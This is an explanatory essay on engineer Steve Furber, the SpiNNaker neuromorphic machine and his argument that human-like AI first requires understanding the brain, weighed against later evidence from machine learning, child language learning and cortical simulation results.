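# Steve Furber on how far AI and brain-inspired computers are from human-like intelligence

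## From the ARM chip to a computer for modelling brains

Steve Furber (born 1953) is a British computer engineer who co-designed the ARM processor, whose descendants run much of the world's mobile computing. He later led the building of SpiNNaker, a machine of about a million processor cores that simulates networks of brain cells. From at least 2008 he publicly argued that nobody knows how the brain processes information, and that machines were therefore far from human-like intelligence. He came to this view as an engineer with a machine to build, and it shaped SpiNNaker's design.

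Furber read mathematics at Cambridge and took a doctorate in aerodynamics, writing his thesis on a computer he had assembled by hand. In 1981 he joined Acorn Computers, a small Cambridge company, and worked on the BBC Micro, a computer for homes and schools. The BBC expected to sell 12,000, but Furber thinks about 1.5 million were sold. Acorn then wanted a faster processor for its next computer and disliked all the 16-bit ones it tried, so it made its own. Sophie Wilson designed the instruction set (the list of operations the chip can perform), and Furber designed the internal organisation that carries them out. The first ARM chip worked on 26 April 1985. Furber moved to the University of Manchester as professor of computer engineering in August 1990 and retired at the end of September 2023, a few days before his interview in cdyf.me's *Steve’s Story*.

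Furber spent most of his first decade at Manchester working on versions of the ARM that had no clock, the signal that synchronizes the parts of an ordinary chip. The brain has no central clock either. When his group later turned to neurons, it hoped this experience might give it an advantage.

### The associative memory problem

Processors had become enormously faster by the late 1990s. In Sharpe's oral history, *Professor Dr Steve Furber* (2018), Furber speaks of a thousandfold gain over several decades. In *SpiNNaker* (2020), which he edited with Bogdan, a former doctoral student, he puts the gain between the first ARM and 1998 at perhaps a hundredfold. Yet the computers of 1998 still struggled with things that very young children find easy, such as recognising a face or picking up a toy. (Software now recognises faces routinely.) Brains do these things with components about a million times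 slower than a computer's, and Furber wanted to know how.

Furber's opportunity came through a grant from Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which was funding researchers with industrial backing on condition that they set off in a new direction. He proposed to work on associative memory, which he already knew from processor design.

A processor reads ordinary memory by giving the number of a location, its address. With an associative memory, it presents a pattern instead, and the memory compares this with every stored pattern and returns an answer only if one matches exactly. Exact matching suits a cache, the small fast store beside a processor, where a near match is useless. But it also makes the memory "brittle", in Furber's word, because one wrong digit in the input prevents a match. He wanted a memory that could cope with slightly wrong inputs, as people do.

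Furber described the problem geometrically to the technology site Gazettabyte in 2023. Each stored pattern is a point in a space of many dimensions, and the memory responds only to an input at exactly that point. To make the memory respond to similar inputs too, the designer widens each point into a region, without letting neighbouring regions overlap too much.

For example, suppose the stored pattern is 10110010. A unit scores each input by adding 1 for every 1 where the stored digit is 1 and subtracting 1 for every 1 where the stored digit is 0. The exact pattern scores 4, any single wrong digit lowers the score to 3, and any two lower it to 2. A unit that responds only at 4 is the old brittle memory, but lowering the threshold to 3 lets it tolerate one error. Such a unit is an artificial neuron, because it multiplies its inputs by positive or negative weights, adds them up and responds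 when the total reaches a threshold.

Furber's group ran into this with every design it tried. He resisted the conclusion for a year or two, then "threw in the towel", a phrase he has used since about 2010, when he told the story to New Electronics in *modelling the brain*. He reasoned that if every approach to soft matching led to neurons, he had better look at the brain.

The inference is a reasonable basis for choosing a research topic, but it proves little about intelligence. The group kept rediscovering the weighted sum and the threshold, which ordinary artificial neural networks also have. The memory problem did not require the other features of real neurons that SpiNNaker later modelled.

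### Neurons, spikes and two sorts of network

A neuron is a brain cell that signals to other cells. Its single output fibre, the axon, branches near the end and forms synapses, the connections through which one neuron affects another. Modellers represent a synapse's strength as a number called its weight. A signal arriving through a synapse with a positive weight makes the receiving neuron more likely to fire, while a negative weight makes it less likely.

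The signal is a spike, a brief electrical pulse that the axon regenerates as it travels. A neuron's spikes all look much alike, so in *Overview of the SpiNNaker system architecture* (a 2012 manuscript), Furber, Lester and colleagues treat a spike's size and shape as probably irrelevant and assume that only its timing carries information.

Engineers have built two kinds of network based on this biology. In *Neuromorphic engineering*, Leugering (2024) describes a model that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts proposed in 1943, in which a neuron outputs 1 if it receives enough stimulation and 0 otherwise. Artificial neural networks, the kind behind today's AI, are programs made of simple connected units that pass numbers to one another and learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. A unit may pass on a number such as 0.73 or 0.02, and in the usual designs its exact timing carries no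 information. Large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next, are networks of this kind.

In a spiking neural network, the units communicate by timed pulses, as neurons do. A unit can only fire or stay silent, so it cannot send a number such as 0.73 directly. It has to convey information through how often it fires, exactly when it fires, or the pattern it makes together with other units. Furber says nobody knows which of these codes the brain uses, or where. Computing with hardware designed on these principles, with spikes for signals and memory placed next to the processing, is called neuromorphic computing.

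### How SpiNNaker works

SpiNNaker is short for Spiking Neural Network Architecture. By 2002 Furber had worked out how its parts would exchange spikes, but he still planned to build the equations for neurons and synapses directly into circuits. He got stuck on this because researchers had several competing models of the neuron and did not agree on how synapses learn. In *Neural systems engineering* (2006), Furber and Temple admitted that anyone trying to emulate the brain had to fill the gaps in the evidence with a good deal of guesswork.

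Furber found the solution during a sabbatical in 2004–05, part of which he spent at Sun Labs in California looking at plans for a supercomputer. Nobody could tell him how much of a neuron's biology matters for processing information and how much merely keeps the cell alive. Fixing one model in silicon, he told New Electronics, was "an irreversible decision that might be wrong". So he modelled the neurons in software and filled the machine with small programmable ARM cores to run it. Software is slower and uses more power than fixed circuits, and the group made up for this with a very large number of energy-efficient processors. The models kept changing over the following twenty years, and in 2023 Furber thought software had been the right choice.

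Each core simulates a group of neurons, in theory up to 1,000 of them. Every millisecond it updates their state by solving a few simple equations. The usual model ignores the shape of a neuron's branching inputs and adds all the inputs together at a single point. In the simplest version, incoming spikes raise a voltage that leaks away between them, and if the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires and the voltage resets. *Beyond LIF Neurons on Neuromorphic Hardware* explains that the cores have no circuitry for floating-point numbers, so the programs use fixed-point arithmetic.

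When a neuron fires, its core sends out a 40-bit packet, with 8 bits for housekeeping and 32 for the number that identifies the neuron. The packet doesn't list the spike's destinations, which could number in the thousands. Instead, each chip has a router with a table that matches the neuron's number to those destinations. The router copies the packet to cores on its own chip, to any of the six neighbouring chips, or to both. *Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2019) compares this with the way an axon branches. The table is an associative memory in which some digits can be marked "don't care", so that a single entry serves a whole population of neurons. The successor machine, SpiNNaker 2, keeps this routing concept, according to *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026).

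A packet takes about 0.2 microseconds to travel from one chip to the next, so a hundred hops take 20 microseconds (0.02 milliseconds). Neurons react over milliseconds, so the delay makes no practical difference to the model. When the spike arrives, the receiving core wakes, fetches the weights of the relevant synapses from the chip's shared memory, and applies them to its own neurons. It goes back to sleep when it has nothing more to do.

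If traffic becomes too heavy, a router may simply drop a packet. Designers of conventional supercomputers go to great trouble to guarantee delivery, but Furber judged that a network of neurons could stand to lose the odd spike. (His team later added a way to put most of the lost packets back.)

All this serves one requirement, biological real time, meaning that one second of brain activity takes one second to simulate. Eugene Izhikevich had already simulated 100 billion neurons, roughly as many as a human brain has, on 27 processors, but one second of activity took 50 days to compute. Furber and colleagues thought real time was essential because they wanted to connect the simulated networks to robots, which can't pause while the simulation catches up.

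### The size of the machine

The complete SpiNNaker has 18 cores on each chip, 48 chips on each board and 1,200 boards. That makes 57,600 chips and 1,036,800 cores, which the Manchester team reached in 2018. On each chip, one core manages the others and one is normally a spare, which leaves 16 to model neurons. Furber told Sharpe that the target of a million cores was arbitrary, and was set that high to force the team to design for scale.

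Furber and colleagues calculate that modelling a billion neurons takes about a million cores. A billion neurons with 1,000 inputs each have 10¹² synapses between them. At 4 bytes per synapse, the weights fill 4 of the machine's roughly 7 terabytes of memory. If each neuron fires ten times a second, 10¹³ signals cross synapses every second. Processing each signal takes about 20 instructions, so the machine must execute 2 × 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Each ARM core executes around 200 million a second, so the machine needs about a million of them.

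A billion neurons is 1% of the human brain by Furber's round figure of 10¹¹ neurons (the book also gives a more exact count of 86 billion). The design has only about 0.1% of the brain's connections, because the billion-neuron figure is based on 1,000 inputs per neuron, while Furber's round figure of 10¹⁵ connections gives the brain about 10,000 per neuron. Furber and colleagues allow for this difference, since a core can model 100 neurons with 10,000 inputs each instead of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 each.

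The neurons are also very simple. Furber's biological colleagues told him that a real synapse involves about 1,500 proteins, each of which affects how it behaves, but SpiNNaker's designers allotted only four bytes to each synapse. When Furber chose software, nobody knew whether a model could safely leave out so much detail. Even a full-size SpiNNaker would have modelled a brain's wiring but omitted most of its biology.

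In a note of May 2005, Furber expected a billion-neuron machine to need 10,000 chips and cost around half a million pounds, with a chip design ready in about three years. The chip took five years and some 40 person-years of work. He reprinted the note in Furber and Bogdan's book and called many of its estimates "horribly optimistic".

### Three meanings of distance

Furber and Temple wrote that the hope behind such machines was to bridge "the very large gulf that separates mankind from machines". People who talk about such a gulf, including Furber, may mean any of three things, and a machine can be close to humans in one sense and far from them in another.

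One is capability, or what the system can do. In Alan Turing's 1950 test, which measures only this, a questioner tries to tell the machine from a person in written conversation. Turing thought a computer would need about a gigabyte of memory to pass, and might have that much by the end of the century. Furber observes in the 2020 book that the typical desktop computer of 2000 had a gigabyte and was a million times more powerful than the Manchester machine of Turing's day, but would still have failed the test.

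Another is mechanism, or whether the system works as a brain does. In his doctorate, Furber asked whether a tiny wasp's trick of clapping its wings together and peeling them apart in flight could make a jet engine more efficient. Jet engines had already been flying for decades without it. Similarly, a program might hold a conversation while working very differently from a brain, and a faithful simulation of a patch of brain tissue might reproduce the right spikes but be unable to do anything useful. Evidence about how a system works therefore doesn't show what it can do, unless somebody also shows that its abilities depend on that mechanism.

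Computers also need more energy and data than brains do. Furber and colleagues put the power the human brain uses at about 25 watts and the power SpiNNaker uses at 90 kilowatts at most. At that maximum, SpiNNaker uses 3,600 times as much power as a brain to simulate a hundredth as many neurons, in much simplified form. A child learns to talk from the speech of the people nearby, while a large language model trains on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

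## 2008 to 2017: the argument that AI must first understand the brain

The case Furber made publicly from 2008 onwards depends on separating the problem of getting a computer powerful enough to simulate a brain from the problem of knowing how to program it. He had already separated them in *A real-time simulation of the human brain* (Furber, 2004), written in November 2004 while SpiNNaker was still a plan. The paper began with the hardware, which he could estimate. Storing one byte for each of the brain's 10¹⁵ synapses would take 10¹⁵ bytes of memory, which would have cost about $100 million at the time. If neurons fire a few tens of times a second, at least 10¹⁶ signals cross synapses every second, and at ten instructions per signal the machine has to execute 10¹⁷ instructions a second. Furber expected one processor to manage 10¹⁰ within ten years, so the machine would need ten million processors.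 At perhaps $100 each, they would cost a billion dollars.

Furber expected these costs to fall, with memory becoming a thousand times cheaper over twenty years. In 2006 Furber and Temple wrote that Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, was closing the gap. Furber gave no date for solving the other problem, which was that nobody knew how neurons code information or how the brain's larger structures are organised. He listed "a breakthrough in our understanding of neural codes" among the things that success depended on. In *Steve Furber at VCF 2013*, a talk at a vintage computing festival, Furber (2013) still said much the same about the brain: "fundamentally we don't know how it works".

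The two problems are harder to separate than this suggests, because the hardware estimate assumes that one byte and ten instructions are enough for a synapse, and nobody can check that without knowing which details of a synapse matter. If each synapse needs a hundred times as much memory and computation, the whole machine will too.

### The power needed to simulate a brain

In *The man who is building a brain*, an undated University of Manchester feature, Furber says that a full-scale computer model of the brain would fill an aircraft hangar and consume tens of megawatts. The brain itself runs on 20 to 25 watts.

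Two of his other figures give much the same answer. In the 2013 talk he said that a SpiNNaker processor uses 40 milliwatts to execute some 200 million instructions a second, which works out at 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ joules per instruction. At the 10¹⁷ instructions a second given in his 2004 note, that is 20 megawatts, or about a million times what a brain uses. Furber's undated Huffington Post essay, *Artificial Intelligence vs The Human Brain*, also gives the ratio as a million.

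The essay uses these numbers to answer warnings about AI from Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking. Computers that could mimic human intelligence would, "at least initially", be the size of hangars, and so a very inefficient substitute for the real thing. In a 2019 interview, ideaXme's *Super ‘Human Like’ Computer*, Furber concluded that a complete model of the brain would pose no real competitive threat to biological brains.

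This may be true of brain simulations, but we can learn little from it about AI built in other ways. The 20 megawatts come from multiplying the number of synapses by the power needed to simulate each one, and a program that simulates no synapses doesn't need that power. Simulating a person adding two numbers would take the hangar and the power station, while a pocket calculator can add them on a small battery. The essay doesn't account for this difference when it applies the estimate to any computer that mimics human intelligence.

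The power needed may also fall. Furber told the festival that the Manchester Baby, the first computer to run a program stored in its own electronic memory, used 5 joules per instruction in 1948. SpiNNaker's processor, 63 years later, was about 25 billion times more efficient. At that average rate, another millionfold improvement would take about 36 years, though Furber warned in the same talk that transistors were approaching the size of atoms.

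Furber's essay also gives a reason for doubt unrelated to power. He calls himself a "singularity sceptic". He describes the singularity as the idea that machine intelligence will be able to improve itself without human help and so grow exponentially, and he names the computer scientist Ray Kurzweil as a believer. Furber suspects that intelligence is not "a simple physical parameter that can be amplified". He writes that it has many dimensions, and gives the example of the kind needed to get a football past opponents into the net. But a machine could start improving itself without having every kind of intelligence. It might only need to be good at designing computers and software.

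### The Lovelace Lecture and Turing's forecast

Furber made a bolder claim in 2015, when he gave the Lovelace Lecture for BCS, the British professional body for computing. According to the abstract, BCS's *Computers and brains* (2015), he argues that the trouble with true artificial intelligence is that we do not yet understand natural intelligence, and that until we do, all discussion of machine intelligence and the singularity is "specious". The abstract refers to him in the third person, so its exact wording may not be his. The abstract for a later talk, Bluedot's *Steve Furber*, describes the same problem in the first person but does not use the word "specious" or mention the singularity.

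Both abstracts start from the Turing test, which no machine had convincingly passed. The BCS abstract adds that this would have surprised Turing, who "believed that all that would be required was more memory".

Turing (1950) predicted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ would play his imitation game so well that, after five minutes of questions, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of telling which player was the machine. He counted storage in binary digits, so this meant a billion bits, or 125 megabytes. Each SpiNNaker chip comes with 128 megabytes, about 1.02 billion bits, so a single chip has all the memory Turing thought necessary. Furber usually gives Turing's figure as a gigabyte, which is eight times too high, but the error doesn't weaken his argument, since ordinary computers reached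 the correct figure even sooner.

Turing was asking for much less than a copy of the brain. Furber's 2004 estimate of 10¹⁵ bytes is eight million times larger than Turing's. Turing thought most of the brain's storage probably held visual impressions, and that higher kinds of thinking used only a very small fraction of it.

Turing did not think memory was enough either. He wrote that the problem was "mainly one of programming". He produced about a thousand digits of program a day, and reckoned that sixty people working at that pace for fifty years might finish the job, a total of roughly 10⁹ digits. Since this was slow, he suggested writing a much simpler program that simulated a child's mind, and then teaching it. He expected that its teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside".

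Turing saw that nobody knew how to write the program, and he proposed a way round this that didn't require anyone to understand the adult brain first, which bears directly on Furber's case.

### Whether understanding has to come first

According to the BCS abstract, no machine thinks in the way Turing had in mind because we know too little about natural intelligence, so research has to return to the human brain.

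The opening claim fairly described the machines of 2015, though large language models have since passed versions of the test. But it doesn't explain why the earlier machines failed. They may have had too little computing power, too little data or a poor training method, and any of these could improve without a better understanding of the brain.

Furber's diagnosis also confuses not knowing what intelligence is with not knowing how the brain produces it. In the Huffington Post essay he attributes the failure to our never having established what intelligence is in people: "we don't know what it is that we are trying to imitate". Taken literally, that is ignorance of the goal, but Turing's test set a goal without first defining intelligence. An engineer can test whether a program recognises faces or holds a conversation, and improve it until it does. Not knowing how the brain does these things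 is a more serious obstacle, but only if there is no other way to do them.

Vision provides a test of whether AI must first understand the brain. In about 2010, in The Engineer's *Inventor of the ARM chip Stephen Furber*, Furber gave it as an example of what SpiNNaker might help to explain. You can recognise your mother whether she is right in front of you or 20 feet away, he said, but programming a computer to do the same was very hard. If researchers could learn how to do it without complicated three-dimensional trigonometry, they would go a long way towards understanding sight. Soon afterwards Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011), in *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning*, trained an artificial neural network at Google on images from YouTube. One of its units learned to respond to faces, and went on responding when the researchers moved a face, changed its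 size or turned it in depth. It learned to do this without anyone programming the trigonometry or first explaining how the brain recognises a face.

An old objection is that aircraft flew without copying birds. Furber's best reply, reconstructed here, would be that aircraft designers still needed aerodynamics, which applies to both birds and aeroplanes. The BCS abstract describes the aim of the research as finding the "information-processing principles at work in natural intelligence", and such principles may carry over to machines that look nothing like a brain. But people can also discover principles by building things, so even if intelligence has an equivalent of aerodynamics, brain research may not be the only or quickest way to find it.

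Computer scientist Rich Sutton makes a historical case against this view in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have beaten methods built on human knowledge. In 1997, a chess computer that relied on massive search defeated the world champion, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in an understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search and learning from self-play brought similar success in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. Researchers kept building systems that worked the way they believed their own minds worked, which helped at first but later held them back.

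Sutton's cases all have a clear measure of success, such as winning a game or transcribing a sentence correctly, and they can't show that search and learning will be enough for everything. They also count less against Furber than they may seem to. Sutton objects to building in "how we think we think", whereas Furber wants to find out how the brain actually works. In the 2013 talk he observed that the brain looks much the same at the back, where it processes images, as at the front, where it handles language, which suggested to him that both use similar algorithms. If he is right, the brain itself may rely on a general learning method of the kind Sutton recommends. (Furber doesn't draw this connection himself.)

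The Google network supports this reply up to a point. Each of its units took input from only a small patch of the layer below, a design that Le and colleagues call biologically inspired, and its alternating layers resembled a scheme that some neuroscientists attribute to the visual system. Its engineers used a few ideas from the brain without having to explain the rest of it. So there is good reason to study the brain, but AI can advance before anyone understands it.

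### One cat and ten million video frames

In The Register's *ARM chip OG Steve Furber* (2017), Furber granted that machine-learning researchers had made "huge strides" without being interested in understanding the brain, but thought they would have to "keep going back to biology". He used the same Google network as an example. It had become good at recognising cats after seeing ten million pictures of them, he said, but a two-year-old who is shown one cat will recognise cats for life.

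He immediately qualified this by noting that the network starts from a random pattern, while the child already has two years' experience of the world and how shapes fit into it, so the cat is a new instance of something familiar. He concluded that training a machine-learning system probably takes more resources than it has to, and that it could take fewer if researchers found out how biology learns from a single example. This claim is much more modest than the one in the BCS abstract, since an inefficient method may still work. In the 2019 interview he called the comparison unfair, though he still thought it showed that "there's something different going on".

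The correct details make the example weaker still. The ten million pictures were unlabelled frames taken at random from YouTube videos, one from each, and not all of them showed cats. Le and colleagues wanted to know whether a network could learn to detect faces from such pictures. They trained it for three days on 1,000 machines to encode each image and then reconstruct it from the code. After training, they tested its units on pictures whose contents they knew. The best unit told faces from other things with 81.7% accuracy, where answering "not a face" every time would have scored 64.8%. The network had also become sensitive to cat faces.

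The frames are therefore closer to the child's two years of looking around than to seeing the single cat. By the age of two, a child who is awake for twelve hours a day has looked at the world for about 31 million seconds. At one view per second, that is three times as many images as the network had, though most of the child's would show the same few rooms. Seeing one cat and hearing its name comes later, when the child attaches a word to a kind of shape it can already pick out. Based on their result, Le and colleagues thought a baby could, at least in principle, learn to group faces together simply by seeing many of them.

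Furber's forecast about biology has held up better than his example. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025), researchers trained vision models on video that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, as an infant's sight does, with the frames kept in their natural order. The models recognised objects more robustly, and the combined training outperformed standard training on object recognition and depth perception. The researchers borrowed from biology the order in which a baby's vision develops, which can be observed without knowing how neurons code information.

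### How much language a child needs

The gap is wider in language than in vision. Children hear roughly 10⁷ to 10⁸ words during early development, while many current large language models train on 10¹² to 10¹³, according to *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026). The models therefore get roughly ten thousand to a million times as many words. The comparison is inexact because the models also learn law, chemistry and programming from that text, which young children don't learn.

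A possible explanation is that children get better at learning as they go. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, analysed vocabulary reports from the parents of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In Frank's model, the odds that a child says a given word grow as a power of age. If the exponent is 1, doubling the age doubles the odds, and each month of listening adds the same amount to the odds. Frank's estimates of the exponent ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At 10.6, doubling the age multiplies the odds by about 1,550.

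Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. The corresponding exponents for the models clustered around 1. Frank notes that a toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a handful of times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. The child in Furber's example, who needs only one cat, is also an experienced learner.

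The reason children's word learning speeds up matters for Furber's argument. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they grow, and if this is the main cause, brain science may well provide the answer. But children also use the words and grammar they already know to work out what new words mean, and engineers might reproduce that with a different training method. Frank's study can't show which matters more, because it fits a statistical model to parents' reports and doesn't manipulate any of the possible causes.

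Other researchers are trying to narrow the gap directly. Since 2023 the BabyLM Challenge has invited them to train models on little text, and Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026), in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, set limits of 10 million and 100 million words for its standard tracks. Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, used even less text, taken from transcripts of what young children in 20 English-speaking families heard and said at home. Trained on all 2.8 million tokens (words or pieces of words), one of their models chose the grammatical sentence of a pair 67% of the time and scored 50% on basic knowledge of the world. Guessing would give 50% on either test. But the model had much less language to learn from than a child gets, and it had only the transcripts, without the sights and objects the words referred to.

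## 2018 to 2023: what the million-core machine showed about the brain

SpiNNaker's main scientific test was the cortical microcircuit model, which researchers at Jülich in Germany published in its final form in 2014. It simulates the neurons beneath about one square millimetre of the surface of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, where most higher functions are thought to take place. The model has about 300 million synapses and 77,169 neurons, roughly a millionth of the number in a human brain. This is the smallest size at which a model can give its neurons both a realistic number of synapses and a realistic chance of being connected to one another. Larger areas of cortex have more neurons but not many more synapses per neuron, so a computer that can simulate this patch should be able to simulate larger ones with more hardware.

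The model has four layers, each with one population of excitatory neurons, whose spikes make other neurons more likely to fire, and one of inhibitory neurons, whose spikes make them less likely to. All the neurons follow the same simple equation. Plesser, Davison and colleagues (2025) explain in *Building on models* that this left little to specify beyond the size of each of the eight populations and the 64 probabilities that a neuron in one connects to a neuron in another. The Jülich researchers took these from anatomical and physiological studies and set the rest of the wiring at random. The simulated patch belongs to a part of the cortex that handles the senses, but it receives no images or sounds. Random spikes or a steady current replace input from the rest of the brain.

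### The first runs

Furber was part of the first team to run the model on SpiNNaker (van Albada, Rowley and colleagues, 2018, *Performance Comparison of the Digital Neuromorphic Hardware SpiNNaker and the Neural Network*). They had to run it 20 times slower than biological real time, so ten seconds of brain activity took 200 seconds to simulate.

The delay came from a mismatch between the model and the machine's design. SpiNNaker's designers had assumed each core would update its neurons every millisecond and each neuron would have about 1,000 inputs. The neurons in the Jülich model have closer to 10,000 inputs, and they need an update every 0.1 milliseconds because their synaptic currents fade in about half a millisecond.

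A core has 200,000 clock cycles in each millisecond. Under the original assumptions, it would spend about 20,000 of them updating neurons and 180,000 processing synapses. Updating neurons ten times as often takes 200,000 cycles, and processing ten times as many synapses takes 1.8 million. The total is 2 million, ten times what the core has, and overheads doubled the delay. Giving each core fewer neurons would have helped, but the team was already down to 80 per core, and going lower would have overfilled the routing tables.

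The results were accurate. The team compared them with those from NEST, a standard simulation program, running on a conventional high-performance cluster. It compared how often neurons fired, how irregularly, and how closely their firing was correlated. The results from the two machines differed about as much as those from two runs of NEST with different random numbers.

But SpiNNaker showed no advantage in speed or energy. The cluster ran the model only about three times slower than real time. At its most efficient setting, the cluster used 5.8 microjoules (millionths of a joule) per synaptic event (one spike arriving at one synapse), while SpiNNaker used 5.9. SpiNNaker's slow run kept it switched on for longer, and its boards did little work for the power they drew.

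### Reaching biological real time

*Real-Time Cortical Simulation on Neuromorphic Hardware* describes how a Manchester team led by Oliver Rhodes, again including Furber, reached real time in 2019. The main obstacle was the number of spikes reaching each core in a single step. Until then, every core had updated its own neurons and processed all the spikes sent to them. Rhodes's team divided this work among groups of cores on the same chip. In each group, one core updated 64 neurons, another processed inhibitory spikes, two shared the more numerous excitatory spikes, and a fifth generated the random background input. The cores in a group passed data through the chip's shared memory, which greatly reduced packet traffic.

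The team also changed the starting voltages of the model's neurons. In the original version, so many neurons began above their firing threshold that more than 4,000 fired in the first step. The new voltages removed most of this burst without affecting the activity that followed.

Each simulated 0.1-millisecond step now had to finish in 0.1 milliseconds of real time, and a core that ran out of time discarded any spikes it had not processed. This lost 0.8% of synaptic events with random input and 3% with a steady current. The firing statistics still matched NEST's. As far as those statistics can show, this supports Furber's judgement that a network of neurons can tolerate losing an occasional spike. The team then ran the model continuously for 12 hours.

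Energy use fell to between 0.60 and 0.63 microjoules per synaptic event, about a tenth of the earlier figure. About 70 to 75% of that energy still went on keeping the machine switched on. The fastest graphics chip in a 2018 comparison had run the model at half of real-time speed, using an estimated 0.47 microjoules per synaptic event, so SpiNNaker's advantage over graphics chips was speed, not energy use. *Constructive community race* (Senk, Kurth and colleagues, 2025), a review that Furber co-wrote, gives a range of 19 to 760 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁵ joules) per synaptic event for a real brain. SpiNNaker therefore used between about 800,000 and 30 million times as much energy per synaptic event as a brain, a range that includes Furber's round figure of a million.

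Other systems overtook SpiNNaker within about two years. The table gives a selection from the results that Senk and colleagues collected.

| System | Year | Speed (real time = 1) | Microjoules per synaptic event |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpiNNaker | 2019 | 1 | 0.60–0.63 |
| Titan RTX graphics card | 2021 | 1.4 | not given |
| Two conventional servers running NEST | 2022 | 1.9 | 0.48 |
| IBM INC-3000, a cluster of reconfigurable chips | 2022 | 4 | 0.28 |
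| RTX 4090 graphics card | 2023 | 3.7 | 0.07 |
| neuroAIx, 35 reconfigurable chips | 2023 | 20 | 0.05 |

SpiNNaker's chips used by far the oldest technology in this list. In his October 2023 interview with cdyf.me, Furber took the machine's early lead as a sign that its architecture has advantages, since it let an old technology compete with much newer ones. That is a fair conclusion about the engineering, but a neuroscientist can now run this particular model faster, and with about an eighth of the energy, on a single consumer graphics card.

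### Why matching the spikes explained so little

Running the model in real time was an achievement in computing, but it did not change the model's limits as an account of the brain. In an interview with ideaXme dated 30 April 2019, Furber said that the model seemed quite accurate, in that it reproduced measured firing rates, but "it doesn't actually do anything".

He gave a fuller explanation to Gazettabyte in 2023, describing the cortex as a black box. Neuroscientists know where its neurons are and how they connect, but not how strong the connections are, how its inputs are coded or what its outputs mean. Researchers can therefore only switch on a model of it and see whether it produces realistic patterns of spikes.

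This is a weak test of whether a model works as a brain does. A program can print letters in the same proportions as English without producing a sentence, and someone who couldn't read English would struggle to say what was missing. The Jülich model is similarly limited. Its synapses have fixed strengths drawn at random, so it has learned nothing and can't learn anything in this form.

Later work showed that the test depends little on individual synapses. Senk and colleagues report that when researchers replaced the varied strengths within each group of synapses with their average, the measured correlations stayed the same, though most of the strengths had varied by only about 10%. A mathematical theory that describes whole populations, without simulating single neurons, also reproduces the main statistics of their activity. A network could therefore pass the test even if it failed to capture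 whatever the brain stores in the strengths of particular synapses.

Others have also criticised the model for not performing a particular function. Plesser and colleagues reply that its creators deliberately made it generic, because many existing models were built to perform a specific function and few were built up from detailed anatomy. They see it as a starting point, and by March 2024 it had served as a building block in 52 peer-reviewed studies. In one line of work, researchers joined two copies side by side to study visual attention. The combined model reproduced two known effects: attending to a place multiplies neurons' responses, while attending to a feature, such as the angle of a line, adds to them. This work contributes to neuroscience, but the credit belongs to the model, which runs on many kinds of computer.

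Furber expected function to matter more as models grew. He told ideaXme that a larger brain subsystem has senses at one end and muscles at the other, so a model of one is much more likely to behave sensibly if researchers connect it to sensors and actuators, in a robot or a virtual world. In The Scientist's *Building a Silicon Brain* (2019), he said that researchers were "beginning to sort of think system-level" instead of only about individual brain regions.

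### How much biology a model needs

Researchers also disagreed about whether neurons this simple could ever explain the brain, however many a machine could run. Furber's working assumption was that the important phenomena arise in networks of simple neurons. He told ideaXme that he was interested only in what brain tissue does, not in the biological details that occupy many neuroscientists. The neuroscientist Henry Markram founded the Human Brain Project, the European programme that SpiNNaker joined in 2013. He held that simplified chips can provide only brain-like functions. If Markram is right, a machine like SpiNNaker might be useful for computing without explaining the brain.

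Furber knew how much he was leaving out. He told Gazettabyte that the 1,500 or so proteins in a synapse put a "very high dimensional space around one synapse". Some cells in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that controls movement and balance, have up to 250,000 inputs, and he called it a mystery how these cells make a sensible judgement from so many inputs.

Work on the Jülich model provides some evidence for each side. The original model has much less low-frequency activity than a real cortex. Researchers later linked versions of it into a model of all the vision-related areas in one half of a macaque's cortex. This larger network still used simple neurons, but its activity was closer to the real pattern, as Furber's assumption would suggest.

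Other results support adding more detail. Plesser and colleagues describe versions in which each population has its own type of neuron, which significantly changed the network's spontaneous activity, but adding randomness to the neurons made no notable difference. The original model has only one kind of inhibitory neuron, while the cortex has several. A separate model with three kinds predicted that some of attention's effects on brain rhythms arise when one kind rapidly inhibits another, which a model with a single kind can't show.

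These results suggest that a useful model needs at least some of the differences between cell types, but they don't show that it needs the 1,500 proteins. SpiNNaker's runs of the original model can't settle the question, because nobody gave the simulated patch a task that it might have failed because it lacked biological detail. The machine could help with such a test, since its neurons are software and, according to ideaXme, it can simulate millions of more complex neurons.

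### The end of the Human Brain Project

The Human Brain Project ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €1 billion. It combined two proposals, one to model the human brain and one to develop neuromorphic computing. Its aim was to build computing infrastructure for neuroscience and brain-related medicine. In 2018 van Albada and colleagues described the large SpiNNaker machine then under construction as "targeting brain-scale simulations". British research funding paid for the machine, while the European project paid for Manchester's software team and the development of SpiNNaker 2.

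In 2019 Furber still hoped this work would benefit both medicine and AI. He told ideaXme that drug companies had largely stopped investing in treatments for brain diseases because they had no models of how the diseases develop, and he hoped SpiNNaker would help to supply such models. He also said that understanding more about the brain would "certainly" help to make computers "a bit more intelligent". He didn't think that AI had arrived yet, and said "what people call AI, I would prefer to badge as machine learning", but he did not say what a machine would have to do to count as AI.

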